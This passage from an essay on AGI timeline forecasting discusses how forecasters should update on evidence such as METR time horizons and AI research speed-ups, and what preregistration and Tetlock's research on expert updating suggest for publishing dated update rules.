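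Six more years without AGI barely change this. After 70 failures, the probability is 1/370 for the next year, still 0.27%, and still about 4% for the next sixteen years. The probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, but almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

The choice of f matters far more.

| First-trial probability f | Next year, after 64 failures | Next year, after 70 failures | Next 16 years, after 64 failures |
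|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.61% | 0.59% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.094% | 0.093% | 1.5% |

Raising f from 1/300 to 1/100 has the same effect on the formula as erasing 200 failed years. Davidson chose f by looking at how long people took to develop other ambitious technologies and to settle well-known mathematical conjectures, and choosing which cases to include takes judgement. Two people who choose different cases will still disagree decades later, even if both follow the rule perfectly. With more virtual successes, the forecast changes even more slowly. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures cut the probability for the next year to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

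Davidson also tried other definitions of an attempt. If each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system counts as an attempt, the central estimate for 2036 is 15%, because companies are scaling up fast enough to make many attempts each year. If each 1% increase in total research effort counts as an attempt, the estimate is 8%. He gave the three versions equal weight, and his overall estimate was 8%.

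No result short of AGI affects the calendar-year forecast, so the model implicitly assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to GPT-4 or a mathematics medal. Epoch AI lists this among the weaknesses Davidson acknowledged. Davidson (November 2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and that he had updated strongly towards shorter timelines. He was responding to the kind of evidence his model leaves out. That doesn't break his rule, since he built the model for someone who knows very little about AI, but a reader could have predicted little of his later thinking from the model.

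### From METR's trend to a date

The AI Futures Project's model relies heavily on measurements of current AI. In the version of December 2025, the calculation goes roughly like this.

1. Start with the time horizon that METR has measured for the best current systems on software tasks.
2. Choose how long the horizon takes to double, and whether later doublings will take less time than earlier ones.
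3. Choose the horizon at which AI could automate all coding.
4. Convert that target into effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This allows for a slowdown if companies can't keep expanding their data centres and staff.
5. Add the feedback from AI that speeds up AI research.
6. Run the model many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range that the forecaster has chosen.

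Later stages cover the automation of "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, and then the growth towards superintelligence.

METR's data can inform the first two steps but not the third, because nobody has measured what length of task AI would have to complete before a company could do without programmers.

A stripped-down version shows how much the third step matters. If the doubling time D stays constant, the time needed to get from a horizon of h to a horizon of H is

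D × log₂(H / h)

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could do so on tasks of about twelve hours. Suppose this task horizon doubles every 135 days, the rate Redwood Research reported for 2025, and a work-year is 2,000 hours. The approximate dates for full coding automation are then as follows.

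| Latest measurement | Three work-years required | One work-year required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, late November 2025 | September 2029 | February 2029 |
| 12 hours, early February 2026 | June 2029 | November 2028 |

The data change down each column, and the rule changes across each row. The new measurement makes the date about three months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it about seven months earlier.

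METR's trend can also lead forecasters to update in opposite directions. In one discussion of the trend, a forecaster suggested that someone at 50% for AGI by 2027 should lower their estimate a little, someone at 20% to 25% should keep theirs, and someone at 10% or less should probably raise theirs. If all three agreed on the likelihood ratio, their estimates would have to move in the same direction. The advice makes sense only if they had expected different trends, so that the measured trend was slower than the first expected and faster than the third expected.

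### titotal's critique

The first version of the model accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does a coder's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the model. As quoted in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal thought a model needed either a strong conceptual justification or validation against existing data before anyone based decisions on it, and that this one had neither.

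Much of the argument was about the second step. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, because the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. A system ten doublings short of the target reaches it in about 3.3 years. A system twenty doublings short has a horizon about a thousand times shorter, yet it reaches the target only 1.1 years later. If every doubling took six months, the gap between the two systems would be five years.

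One critic complained that the model's forecast was almost completely insensitive to the length of task that AI could currently do. The first reply was that the medians in the critic's own graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, but its writer later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. If the forecast is this insensitive, new measurements of task length can hardly change it, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model as an update rule. Most of the forecast then comes from the assumption that doublings of task length speed up.

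Kokotajlo and a co-author agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and offered a $500 bounty, but they rejected the central criticisms. They said they had never asked people to trust the model completely and that they also used other evidence. titotal declined to propose another model, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that would work even under extreme uncertainty.

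The reply is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it means that the model is only part of the authors' rule. The model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, for example, while Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had a personal median of 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown errors. To work out his new forecast, readers who put new data into the model would also need to know how he adjusts the result.

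### Later in December, earlier in April

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December 2025 and put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because the authors had changed a rule. They now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. METR's trend did not justify a delay, since the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically.

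The shift of three to five years is between two models, and their authors' own beliefs may have changed by a different amount. Lifland had never fully accepted the earlier date. The authors have said that the scenario in *AI 2027* was faster than their median forecasts, though close to what most of them thought was the single most likely date. In January 2026, Lifland clarified how their forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*, and the group added a link to the clarification at the top of its December announcement.

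*AI 2027* also provides a simple rule, because readers can compare actual progress with its dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. The February estimate of 65% depended on how they averaged the predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, but fixing the method in advance would have left less room for choice.

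The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. This milestone is defined as the point when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

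The cut reduces the required horizon by about 1.6 doublings. That shortens the forecast by seven months if each doubling takes 135 days, or by eleven months at the historical 210 days. His median moved by about a year and a half, so the cut explains roughly two-fifths to two-thirds of the change. He may have had good reasons for the cut, but a reader who kept his old requirement and entered the new measurements would have moved much less. That reader could reasonably ask him to justify the new requirement separately from the evidence that AI was improving.

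### When METR could no longer measure the horizon well

The measurements were also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 16 months of progress at 135 days per doubling, about as large as Kokotajlo's whole revision in April. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that its tasks had become nearly too easy to distinguish the best systems, that it had few very long tasks, and that it often had to guess how long people would take on them.

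The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times are wrong by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of growth at the 2025 rate. A forecaster who compares the horizon with a fixed requirement, such as one work-year, needs both the level and the growth rate to be right.

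METR's tasks also may not represent real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared METR-based projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It found that AI could handle only much shorter tasks in messy real research, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If Naam is right, the model would give dates that are too early even if METR measured its own tasks perfectly.

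The AI Futures Project had already changed its inputs in August 2026. The project wanted to rely less on the time horizon, because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to full coding automation and because people disagreed so much about whether the trend would accelerate. It added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their software engineers, and gave uplift the most weight.

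In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder around May 2028.

This rule is clearer than the one it replaced. It predicts that uplift will reach 3 in January 2027, and if it does, the forecast should not change. If uplift is still 2 then, the date moves five months later, or more if Kokotajlo also concludes that doublings take longer. But uplift is harder for outsiders to check. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that it had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own estimate was too low because people who found AI useful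 were less likely to take part.

The August revision barely changed the dates, but it changed what they referred to. The authors decided that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. Their earlier documentation had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the authors had not. Readers who compare an August date with an April one may therefore be comparing forecasts that rest on different assumptions.

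Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, revenue and uplift methods all gave him about the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. I give this agreement little weight because he supplied the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but they admit that they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### A result the model had considered unlikely

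On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as it had been historically, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

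The authors then did something close to textbook conditionalization. They kept the old model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the estimated speed-up. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% probability on this happening before 2029.

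Rather than simply adopt February 2027, they concluded that the milestone would probably arrive at some point in 2027. Other methods had given dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also began looking for faults in the model. This was sensible, because an observation that is very unlikely under a model is evidence against the model, and anyone who only filters the model's simulations ignores that evidence. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model, and thought that if it was seriously wrong, a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. The chance under the model was 4%, so the two explanations have weights of 0.9 × 4% and 0.1 × 30%, and after the observation there is about a 45% chance that the model is wrong.

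The date also depended on which facts the simulated futures had to match. Adding the requirement of a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because the futures that met it had been accelerating more slowly.

If METR's estimate is right, the main change to the forecast in December 2025 went in the wrong direction. The authors had lengthened their forecast largely because they expected AI to help less before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, AI was helping more than in almost all of their simulations. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this help was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario.

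The AI Futures Project had, however, correctly said in advance how the spread of its forecasts would change. Asked what a year of data from 2026 should do to its uncertainty, it answered that the uncertainty should shrink on average, and probably would if timelines came to look shorter. If timelines came to look longer, the uncertainty might grow, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years. In November the forecasts moved earlier and became more concentrated.

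Some of this update may have been overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argued that many people were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' own statements seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A model that its authors run once a quarter can't reflect such a figure until the next run, even if its update rule is clear.

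Outsiders also can't check the new input's reliability. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report, saying it could help competitors. The February date treats a speed-up of 1.7 as known, although METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3. A reader who doubts the estimate could use Jeffrey's rule to average the model's forecasts over several possible speed-ups, but would have to choose the weights without seeing most of the underlying data.

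## What preregistration in science offers timeline forecasters

An update rule closely resembles preregistration in science. Researchers who preregister a study publish a dated plan with their hypothesis, methods and analysis before they collect data, so that readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Psychologists have done this for over a decade, so there is now some evidence on how it changes published results and how often researchers keep to their plans.

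### The faults that preregistration addresses

Concern about psychologists' methods grew after Daryl Bem published studies that appeared to show that people can see into the future. According to *Study preregistration*, critics often blamed questionable research practices, such as choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results, running many analyses, selecting data and leaving failed studies unpublished. Many mainstream studies used methods similar to Bem's, which suggested that they might be just as unreliable.

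Suppose a researcher looks for an effect that doesn't exist, and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding it anyway. With ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A preregistered plan names the analysis that counts before the researcher sees the results. AI forecasters have the same freedom as a researcher without a plan when they read through a month of benchmark results and only then decide which one was important.

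Preregistering a study is little help if nobody publishes it. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. If half of all trials were positive, about two-thirds of the published trials would be positive.

Registered Reports address this problem. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now use it. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone collects data. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Researchers can add exploratory analyses later, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

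Timeline forecasters can easily publish their updates selectively, even without a journal to do the selecting. They post when there is a dramatic AI result, but may not mention it when a deadline passes. Suppose many forecasters have rules like the one in the running example, and E occurs for 32% of them. If they published their updates at the same rates as the antidepressant trials, 98% when E occurs and 48% when it doesn't, about half of the published updates would be upward.

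### Positive results in Registered Reports

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

If psychologists reported all their results, a success rate of 96% would be very unlikely. Researchers commonly aim for a sample large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, so about a fifth of such studies should fail even if every hypothesis tested were true.

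Some of the gap between the two formats may have other causes. Studies were not randomly assigned to a format, and researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt their hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues call reduced publication bias or fewer false positives a plausible factor, but they don't claim that it explains the whole gap.

*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons that grouped ordinary preregistered studies with Registered Reports. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications and 79% of others. Toth and colleagues found them in 48% and 66%, respectively. These gaps of 15 and 18 percentage points are much smaller than the 52 points for Registered Reports alone. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that a dated plan lowers the share of positive results less by itself than when combined with reviewers and a promise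 to publish.

Committing to a plan doesn't seem to make research less original. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

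### How often researchers follow their plans

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first articles to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, from 2015 to 2017. These articles had 38 preregistered plans. The researchers set aside four because they couldn't be sure which document was the final plan, and seven because the plans lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies. Two studies followed their plan completely, and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose.

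Undisclosed deviations were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12 studies). Some were trivial. Authors told the auditors that they had left out steps they considered routine, such as removing duplicate internet addresses, or had changed an analysis because a journal reviewer suggested it. Claesen and colleagues stress that the deviations are not evidence of manipulation, and that following a bad plan would make a study worse. But readers who see the badge and don't open the plan will assume that the researchers followed it.

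Claesen and colleagues also describe two later audits. Ofosu and Posner studied 93 plans in economics and political science. They found that 18% of the papers included tests of hypotheses that weren't in the plan, without disclosure in 82% of those papers. Heirene and colleagues found undisclosed deviations in 13 of 20 preregistered gambling studies, although adherence improved between 2017 and 2020.

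Such audits make vague plans look better than they should. When Claesen and colleagues had reasonable doubt about whether a study had departed from its plan, they recorded no deviation. Heirene and colleagues couldn't determine adherence for 40.6% of their scores because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, gave too little detail. A forecaster could likewise get a perfect record by announcing rules too vague to break. If nobody can assess whether a forecaster followed an update rule, auditors should therefore count that rule separately from the ones the forecaster followed.

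### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

Most preregistered studies test one team's idea. A dispute about timelines is more like an adversarial collaboration, the format of the 2023 study of AI risk. Scientists on opposing sides can go further than that study did by agreeing on an experiment and then running it.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment by the Cogitate consortium. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and the most suitable network is probably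 towards the back of the brain.

Supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed beforehand on the experiment, the predictions and which results would count as a pass or a fail. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as a picture stayed in view. Workspace theory predicted a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. In epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked the picture's duration, and integrated information theory passed this test. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded the predicted pair of bursts. But integrated information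 theory failed another test, because regions at the back of the brain didn't stay synchronised while people looked at the pictures.

The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of each theory found encouragement in it. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* stresses that several analyses confirmed key predictions of workspace theory, including the burst after a picture appears. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results supported two of their three predictions. They suggested that the experiment may have missed the synchrony because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

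They also complained that the consortium had loosened a preregistered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues had disclosed such a change and reported that the stricter rule gave similar results.

The theorists' explanations may be correct, but neither side said in advance how much a failed prediction would lower its confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether either side has changed its mind too little. The consortium had given some predictions more weight than others but had no formula for combining them, and the paper calls for a quantitative framework to do so.

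Joel Snyder, a psychologist whom Zimmer (2025) interviewed for the *New York Times*, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions as those tested in the experiment. If so, a successful prediction favours a theory over its rival in the experiment, but not over other theories that make the same prediction.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the project, thought the main supporters of either theory were very unlikely to change their minds, whatever the outcome. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), he repeats a point made by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, an adviser to the project, that such collaborations can be worthwhile because everyone else might change theirs. The same reasoning supports publishing an update rule even if committed opponents will ignore it.

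### Bayesian adversarial collaboration

In 2023, Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed a version of this method called Bayesian adversarial collaboration. Researchers compare how probable each theory made the results, rather than asking which theory an experiment refutes. They can then add up the evidence from several experiments, so no single experiment has to be decisive.

The Intrepid consortium, a second group testing theories of consciousness, plans to analyse its results this way. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes one of its experiments, which tests whether people's experience of space is distorted around the eye's blind spot, as integrated information theory predicts.

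The method is useful when one side has little idea what to expect. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, another paper from the consortium, explains that an experiment designed around one theory can require rival theories to add assumptions before they yield a prediction. Proponents of those rivals may then have little confidence in the prediction. Suppose, using invented figures, that integrated information theory gave the distortion a 90% probability and a rival theory gave it 50%. Finding the distortion would favour integrated information theory by a factor of 1.8, but failing to find it would favour the rival by a factor of 5, a difference that a pass or fail result would hide.

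Short- and long-timeline forecasters could use the method without running an experiment, by publishing their probabilities for the same observations.

### What carries over to forecasting

Forecasters can date their written plans and disclose any deviations from them, almost exactly as scientists do. They can also borrow from Registered Reports by asking someone who disagrees with them to check the plan's wording before anyone knows the result, and by promising to publish their new forecast on a fixed date whatever happens. A neutral person can decide whether E occurred, as neutral teams ran the Cogitate experiment.

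Other safeguards require control over the data. The Cogitate consortium used three recording methods and large samples so that the absence of a signal would be informative. For two of those methods, it refined its analysis on data from a third of the participants, then tested the predictions on the rest. Forecasters lack that control because AI companies decide what to build, test and disclose. If no system passes a test because no company entered one, a forecaster learns much less than an experimenter does from a well-designed study that finds nothing.

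Forecasters also have only one history to observe. They can't rerun 2027 and 2028 to see whether a pass was a fluke, or try out a rule on a third of the future. In the running example, a system has a 20% chance of passing even if AGI isn't coming by the date, and the forecaster may not find out until 2039 whether it was. They can therefore learn little from a single outcome about whether their likelihoods were reasonable. To test those likelihoods, they would need many rules about different events, but AI results tend to be closely related.

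Definitions can also change during the wait. People may mean something else by "AGI" in 2039, and organisers may revise a test after a year. Even the AI Futures Project, which documents its forecasts in detail, changed its dates' assumptions about deliberate slowdowns from one forecast to the next. A forecaster can reduce this problem by specifying which published definition and which version of the test the forecast uses.

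### Precise plans and weak theories

A careful plan can still test a poor idea. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that how well a statistical test distinguishes between theories depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents the theory behind it. If the model represents the theory poorly, better statistics do little to improve the theory. They also see little reason to think that preregistration will lead researchers to develop better theories.

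The objection is more serious for timelines, because the theory that connects a test to AGI may consist of just two probabilities. A forecaster who writes 80% and 20% because they feel about right is guessing. If a system passes the test and the forecaster raises their forecast from 20% to 50% as the rule requires, the rule's precision may hide how little supports it.

Nosek, Beck and colleagues defend preregistration in *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, arguing that it reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice and separates planned from unplanned work. They think this helps people judge how uncertain a finding is. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) describes preregistration as harm reduction. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepts in a published response that work applying behavioural science is only as good as the theories it draws on.

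These replies don't show that preregistration fixes weak theory, but it can be useful even if it doesn't. A forecaster who writes down 80% and 20%, instead of saying only that a pass "would change my mind", gives critics specific numbers to dispute. They can ask why the chance of a pass without AGI is 20% instead of 40%, and the forecaster has to find a reason or change the number.

In *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?*, Rubin (2020) also questions whether readers learn anything more from researchers' original plans if the researchers give clear reasons for their present hypotheses and methods. The argument is strong when those reasons are complete, as in a mathematical proof. But a timeline forecast depends on judgements that nobody can fully write down, so readers can't check a figure of 35% from the stated reasons alone. The forecaster's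 earlier figure of 50% helps them because the forecaster chose it before knowing which answer would be convenient.

### The costs of publishing

A published number can look more exact than the judgement behind it. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of a pass is between 70% and 90% if AGI is coming by the date, and between 10% and 30% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a pass could then be anywhere from 2.3 to 9. A pass would raise their forecast from 20% to between 37% and 69%, and no pass would lower it to between 3% and 10%.

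Publishing these ranges next to the central figures would be more honest, and the rule would still exclude some responses. For example, a forecaster who stopped at 35% after a pass would break the rule. The ranges also create a temptation to pick the convenient end after seeing the result, so the forecaster should treat the central figures as the announced ones.

Publishing a forecast may also make it harder to revise. During 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, moved his median date for AI that fully automates AI research from about January 2032 to January 2034. He published the change partly to leave a record, but he considered the risk of staying too close to his earlier numbers a serious downside. He thought that if he updated as much as he should, his forecasts would move around a lot and be somewhat incoherent, because his past views would always look somewhat confused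 to him later.

This is a good reason not to treat an old forecast as something to defend. But Greenblatt's case also shows the trouble with not keeping an exact record. He had partly worked out his figures for the start of the year from an earlier comment, and wasn't sure he would have given the same numbers at the time. Forecasters can limit anchoring by writing down their new credence before they reread the old rule, and then publishing both.

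Writing a good rule also takes time, which Lakens (2025) lists as the main barrier to preregistration in a survey with 288 responses. Forecasters would do better to write a full statement for each of the few observations they expect to change their forecasts most than to write one for every new model.

### A complete statement for the running example

Suppose the forecaster in the running example files a statement on 1 January 2027 about an imaginary test. An independent organisation has an AI system do an office manager's job at 20 small firms for four weeks each. Judges compare its work with an experienced professional's without knowing which is which. The system passes if nobody steps in to help it and the judges rate its work at least as highly as the professional's at 16 or more of the firms.

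| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | By 31 December 2039, more than half of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel agree that AGI exists, on the institute's 2026 definition. If the panel no longer exists, three judges named in this statement decide. |
| Present credence | 20% |
| Observation | An AI system passes version 1 of the office test. |
| Source | The organisers' public list, which records every attempt as a pass or a fail |
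| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Chance of a pass | 80% if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false, which makes 32% overall |
| Credence after a pass | 50% |
| Credence without a pass | 14% at the end of 2027 and 6% at the deadline |
| Exception for training | After a pass, 30% if the developers trained the system on close copies of the test's tasks, and 70% if the organisers confirm that they didn't |
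| Exception for a disputed pass | An average of the credences with and without a pass, weighted by the probability that the pass is genuine |
| Exception for withdrawal | If the organisers withdraw the test before any system passes, the latest credence stands and the rule ends. The forecaster considers this equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. |
| Other departures | The forecaster publishes the new figure next to the announced one, names the fact or error responsible, and gives its effect on the odds. |
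| Dates of review | Within a week of any pass, on 31 December 2027, and on 31 January 2029 |

The final review comes a month after the deadline so that the organisers have time to confirm late results. It takes place even if nothing has happened, because that is when the forecaster is most likely to forget to lower the forecast.

The 14% figure assumes that the first pass is equally likely to come in either year. Of the hundred possible futures, 16 would then contain a pass by the end of 2027, and the hypothesis would be true in 8 of those. It would be true in 12 of the other 84, which gives 14%. Without this intermediate figure, the forecaster could stay at 20% for two years and then have to drop 14 points in a day.

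The exception for training uses the 30% and 70% from the earlier puzzle example. They average to the announced 50% because the forecaster expects half of all passes to come from systems trained on close copies of the tasks.

Another forecaster can keep the wording and change only the numbers. Someone who starts at 2% and accepts the same likelihoods would enter 7.5% after a pass and 0.5% if the deadline arrives without a pass.

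## Whether experts update as much as they said they would

Forecasters who publish the figures they would adopt after a given result may not adopt them when it arrives. The most direct evidence on whether people follow through comes from political forecasting. For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to predict political and economic events. A chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examines whether they changed their minds as much as their own earlier probabilities required. Tetlock calls those earlier statements reputational bets.

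In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. In the basic forecasting task, they rated how likely each of three outcomes was on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

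### Measuring an update

A forecast of an election does not determine what an expert should believe afterwards, just as a forecast of E does not determine a timeline. For the reputational bets, experts therefore also said how likely the outcomes were if their own view of events was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. These probabilities and the expert's initial confidence in their own view determine how confident Bayes' rule requires them to be once they know the outcome. Tetlock compared that required change with the change the expert made. One can write the comparison as a fraction:

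fraction moved = (new credence − old credence) / (required credence − old credence)

In the running example, the forecaster starts at 20% and should go to 50% if a system passes the test. If they publish 35% after a pass, they have moved 15 of the 30 points, so the fraction is one half. It is zero if they stay at 20%, and negative if they drop to 15%.

The fraction depends on the scale. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and in log-odds the move to 35% covers about 55% of the distance to 50%. The two scales differ more at low credences. Someone who should go from 2% to 7.5% but stops at 4% has covered 36% of the distance in percentage points and just over half of it in log-odds. The fraction can also be very large when the required change is tiny. A forecaster who should rise from 20% to 21% but goes to 22% has moved 200% of the required amount, though the overshoot hardly matters. The fraction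 is therefore more useful when averaged over many updates than for judging a single one.

Collins reports that experts nearly always gave the odds that would hold if their own interpretation was correct, and that few took the rival view into account unless asked. A forecaster who doubts that AGI is coming would make this mistake by giving E a 20% chance. The right figure is 32%, because it includes the futures in which they are wrong about AGI.

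### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock placed his experts on a scale from hedgehogs to foxes, terms he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and are quicker to criticise their own. When events contradicted their forecasts, foxes moved 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs moved 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes moved 60% of the required amount and hedgehogs 80% when events matched their forecasts.

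To apply these fractions to timelines, suppose the forecaster at 20% updates like the average fox or hedgehog. They think AGI probably won't arrive by the date, so E counts against their view and the absence of E supports it.

| | Credence if E occurs | Credence if E does not occur | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Fox | 38% | 11.5% | 20% |
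| Hedgehog | 26% | 8.7% | 14% |

The fox updates too little on either outcome, but the two errors cancel on average. Before anything has happened, the hedgehog can expect to end up at 14%, six points closer to certainty that AGI isn't coming. This violates conservation of expected evidence, and it would happen again with every new signpost.

The fox may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that they misstated the likelihoods. Suppose they thought E was 61% likely with AGI and 25% likely without it, but exaggerated when they announced 80% and 20%. Then 38% and 11.5% would be exactly the right credences. Experts might easily exaggerate this way when describing a rival's view, because they are inclined to make it sound more extreme than it is. For the hedgehog's credences to be right, the probabilities would have to be about 85% and 62%. E would then have been 66% likely all along,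 so it should not have surprised the hedgehog. These are averages for groups of people applied to an invented case, but they suggest that misstated likelihoods could explain much of the foxes' failure to update as much as they said they would, and much less of the hedgehogs'.

Tetlock's results and the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in volunteers' forecasts both fit the pattern of overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. The volunteers revised their forecasts repeatedly as news came in, and much of it was presumably minor, whereas a reputational bet concerns a single outcome that the expert has said would favour one view over another.

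### Seven defences

Experts whose forecasts had failed usually had an explanation. LeCompte lists seven kinds:

1. The test of the forecast was flawed.
2. An improbable shock from outside changed the course of events.
3. The predicted outcome almost happened.
4. The forecast was right, but the timing was wrong.
5. The future is hopelessly unpredictable.
6. It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.
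7. It was bad luck.

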